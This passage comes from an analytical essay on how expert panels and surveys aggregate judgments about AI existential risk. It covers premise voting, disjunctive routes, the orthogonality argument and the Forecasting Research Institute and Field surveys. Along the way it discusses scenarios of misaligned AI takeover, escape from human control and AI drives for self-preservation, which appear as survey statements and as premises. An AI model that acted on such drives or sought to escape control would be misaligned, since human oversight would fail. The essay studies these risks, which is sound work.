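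The division has no step at which people regain control after a takeover, a possibility on which Aschenbrenner and the superforecasters based much of their hope. It also excludes accidents and deliberate misuse. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a society should accept for faster economic growth, rather than using the division to forecast. They conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety even if the risk is low.

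### Separate routes to catastrophe

People who worry about AI often have several separate reasons instead of one chain. One published list contains ten arguments, including that AI systems could become a second, more capable species, that they could act too fast for people to supervise, that they could help someone build catastrophic weapons, and that competition among many systems could produce a result nobody wants. If any one route is enough, the argument is disjunctive and the panel's problem reverses:

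| | Misaligned AI takes over | People misuse AI | Competition pushes humans aside | Some route leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 4 | No | No | No | No |
| Expert 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The panel rejects every route by four votes to one, but expects a catastrophe by three to two. Premise voting would declare humanity safe.

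Now suppose that expert 4 expects a technical plateau, expert 5 expects alignment to succeed, and the panel votes on the four survival stories. It rejects each of them by at least four to one, so premise voting now implies that humanity is doomed, even though no expert has changed their mind. Whoever chooses whether the panel votes on dangers or defences therefore decides the verdict, unless the panel votes directly on the conclusion.

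Probabilities can produce the same pattern within one person. An expert who gives each of ten routes to catastrophe a 10 per cent chance would reject all ten as unlikely. Yet the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent if the routes are independent, and 10 per cent if they are ten descriptions of the same event. The list of ten arguments includes a warning that many of them do not concern independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence, and one of the ten is that experts are worried. A panel that combined them as independent routes would exaggerate the danger, just as a sceptic can understate it by adding steps to a chain.

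No survey discussed here shows a panel rejecting every route and accepting that one of them is likely. A readers' poll on the ten arguments asked whether each was compelling, not whether it described something likely. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). The two groups gave probabilities of 30 and 40 per cent to severe harm within a thousand years, a category covering five outcomes: three kinds of extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being. If those totals were spread evenly, each outcome would get 6 to 8 per cent. At a 50 per cent threshold, the typical participant would reject each outcome, but would also reject the conclusion that one of them is likely, because the totals are below half.

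### When a premise changes its meaning

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) describe another way to accept every step of an argument and reject the result. The argument they discuss has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the first premise, the word means a general ability like ours, which includes thinking about one's goals and changing them, while in the second it means only skill at achieving whatever goals one has.

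A panel could therefore accept both premises unanimously and be right to reject the conclusion, because the premises do not imply it. The problem does not come from disagreement among members or from their doubts about each premise adding up, so no way of counting the votes would reveal it.

The objection is weaker than it may seem. That people can reflect on their goals does not mean every reflective agent would end up with goals that are safe for humans, and a catastrophe requires only that some do not. Carlsmith's argument largely avoids the problem because he defines his systems by what they can do, such as making plans and understanding power, rather than by how intelligent they are.

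### Where experts disagree

The collaboration shows how much the verdict depends on the first step of an argument. The 22 participants worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Over that time, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. But the groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the concerned at 88 per cent and the sceptics at 90.

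If the argument has two steps, arrival and then catastrophe, the groups agree on the first and differ by a factor of about 170 on the second. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four sources of the disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
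- how well society will respond

If these were the four steps, someone who gave each one 67 per cent in the dangerous direction would put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and someone who gave each 19 per cent would put it at about 0.13 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary disagreements on four questions can produce an enormous disagreement about the total. A vote on the conclusion would hide that disagreement, since the typical member of either group would reject the conclusion.

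The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change their minds. They expected the world to change slowly, and their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. The project chose participants because they disagreed, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to find the concerned ones, so the participants' estimates are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

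A broader sample comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
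| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

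The table leaves out statements about AI welfare and about whether safety work wastes time. If everyone answered every question, at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These views are compatible, since an exaggerated risk can still deserve attention.

Field finds two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that they can switch it off and that the risks are overstated, while people who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect drives for self-preservation. A panel can accept every step but reject the conclusion when its members doubt different steps. This will happen less often if experts accept or reject the steps together, as in these clusters. But Field's map of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, so many experts could still hold mixed opinions like those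 of Carlsmith's reviewers.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with the ideas on which the arguments rely. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that better explanations might help, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The percentages are rough because the response rate was 10 per cent and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

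These answers cannot show whether experts' views on the steps fit their overall probability of catastrophe, because levels of agreement cannot be multiplied like probabilities. Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts for the four probabilities in their model. The collaboration asked for both the chance that powerful AI arrives and the chance of catastrophe. In each group, the median for catastrophe is lower than the median for arrival, so the two are compatible. This is a very weak test, because almost any probabilities for the steps the collaboration did not ask about would pass.
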